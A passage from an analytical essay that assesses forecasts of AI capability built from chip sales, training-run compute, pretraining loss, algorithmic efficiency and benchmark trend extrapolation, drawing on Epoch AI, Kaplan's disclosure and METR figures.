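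McGuire's conclusion about total output has therefore held up. The 17-fold gap is less certain, because it seems to depend on Nvidia's roadmap as much as Huawei's. In March 2025 Nvidia planned for each Rubin Ultra package to do about 35 petaflops in FP8. Huawei's 1,024-chip machine does 1,000 petaflops, or about 1 per chip, and the company says the Ascend 960 will double that. Dividing 35 by 2 gives 17.5, the same figure Epoch AI reports for 2027. If Nvidia has halved the number of dies in Rubin Ultra, as SemiAnalysis reported, the gap would be only about ninefold. Nvidia now looks less likely than Huawei to deliver what McGuire's estimate assumed.

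Comparing roadmaps also cannot show how many chips Huawei would have made without the controls. Epoch AI's finding that high-bandwidth memory is Huawei's main bottleneck is more relevant, since the controls restrict that memory. The finding weakens the opinion article's claim that Huawei's domestic memory supply proved the controls were failing.

### From chips sold to the size of a training run

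Dean's forecast for a model trained between July 2025 and February 2026 covered every step from chip sales to a training run, so it shows which steps introduce errors.

| Step | Dean's forecast | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the world | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold and 16 million running at the end of 2025 |
| Chips at the leading AI company | 9%, or 1.6 million | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had under 4 million |
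| Chips used for training runs | 40% of those, or 650,000 | About 42,000 would be enough for 10^26 operations in three months |
| Operations in the run | 4 × 10^27 | Under 10^26 for most Claude models released in 2026 |

The last forecast follows from the one above it. An H100 can do 10^15 operations a second in FP16, and Dean assumed chips would run at about 30 percent of that speed. At that rate, 650,000 H100s would do about 4 × 10^27 operations in eight months, or 21 million seconds.

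About a fifth of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. Installation can also come well after a roadmap date. Nvidia had announced Rubin Ultra for 2027, but Nesov expected customers to install most of their Rubin Ultra systems only in 2029, and he wrote before the reported delay to the chip's cabinet. The count of running chips also depends on vendors' claims, because Epoch AI uses each chip's on-paper FP8 speed to convert it to H100-equivalents.

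OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had less than a quarter of the chips that were running. The share Dean gives the leading company is consistent with this. A vendor's sales figures would not have shown that share, since most of these chips belong to cloud companies.

The forecast seems to have gone wrong in estimating how much of a developer's computing goes to one training run. Dean assumed that the leading company would spend 40 percent of its computing on training runs in 2025 and 5 percent on research experiments. In Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, however, experiments took most of the research budget. A developer may also train a model on fewer chips than it has. Meta trained Llama 4 on about 32,000 H100s, although people had expected it to use more than 100,000.

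Anthropic disclosed the size of its own runs on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, wrote the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing behind Claude. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations, less than a fortieth of Dean's forecast.

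The comparison is not quite fair to Dean, who was forecasting the leading company's largest run and used OpenAI as his example. OpenAI has not published its totals. Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so its biggest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so their runs may be larger.

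Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations in FP8, partly because Nvidia had designed Rubin to be so fast in that format. After the disclosure, he assumed BF16 instead and halved his estimate of the hardware from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. He also had to lower his estimates of the model's size and of how efficiently Anthropic's chips run it. He could fit the new number by adjusting so many assumptions, which shows that hardware data constrain such estimates only loosely.

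### From a training run to capability

Kaplan also published data on how training relates to capability. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, and pretraining loss measures its prediction error. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and software rewards good results. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article. The capability score combines many benchmarks, and the two companies' losses are on different scales.

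| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two Claude models had almost the same loss, but the later one scored much higher. GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan attributes the differences to reinforcement learning. METR, an independent evaluator, similarly found in November 2026 that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling 4 to 10 times as fast since the start of the year, but the capability score had not sped up to match.

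Even a forecaster who knew exactly how well a model had been pretrained could be badly wrong about what it could do, and a chip order gives far less information.

### Algorithms and computing

Kaplan attributes the small training runs to algorithmic progress, which he says has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run.

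Outside estimates support the same conclusion, though less strongly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a developer's training runs had also grown 3.3-fold a year, in line with the world's stock of chips, the combined gain would be about 20-fold a year, with algorithms accounting for about 60 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms' share must have been higher at Anthropic, where most runs stayed under 10^26 operations.

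Algorithmic gains this fast also affect Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast. Their most plausible path to affordable AGI by 2043 required models to use 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing, with cheaper chips supplying the rest of the savings. At sixfold a year, that reduction in computing would take four or five years, although greater efficiency on today's tasks does not guarantee that models will learn everything a human can do.

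Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need it to run experiments, generate training data and carry out reinforcement learning. More chips let researchers test more ideas, some of which become algorithms that make the next training run cheaper. Chip sales may therefore still help predict capability, but through the number of experiments companies can run rather than the size of their largest training run. Nobody has published a reliable rate for converting chip sales into capability.

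Some of the progress credited to algorithms may also come from increased computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design saves 10 percent at 10^20 operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25, so a developer without the larger run would get almost none of the benefit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a real case, the transformer, whose advantage over the earlier LSTM design grew as models got bigger. Davidson thinks AI companies probably remeasure their algorithms every few months at close to their current scale, which would keep this distortion small in their own figures.

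Anthropic also had reasons to stress algorithms. Kaplan was arguing against a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories should slow down at agreed levels of pretraining loss. Anthropic wants US regulators to cover developers whose training runs exceed 10^25 operations, because state laws with a threshold of 10^26 would not cover some of Anthropic's strongest models. But a lower threshold would bring more of its models under regulation, and McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure helps competitors.

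### Forecasting from shipments and from performance

Some forecasters start from what vendors have delivered instead of what they promise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how its researchers estimate the number of each type of chip that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold. They use earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' research and news coverage, and give ranges as well as central estimates. Much of this information still comes from vendors, but auditors check a company's past revenue, which they cannot do for its 2030 forecast. However, shipments only describe the past, so Epoch AI's data could have corrected Dean's starting point but could not have shown whether growth would continue.

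Other forecasters extrapolate from the performance of models instead of from hardware. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six methods on past data. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's training computation or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on people's preferences between models' answers, and then used it to predict the score. For their own forecasts, they chose a method that predicted the rating from the release date and the score from the rating, without using computation.

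Extrapolating AI performance avoids the uncertain step of inferring capability from chips, but it can miss a change of pace. In early 2025, the length of software task that AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months. By November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted much slower progress. METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI helping with the research. In 2025, neither Nvidia's roadmap nor the number of chips it had shipped would have revealed that change.
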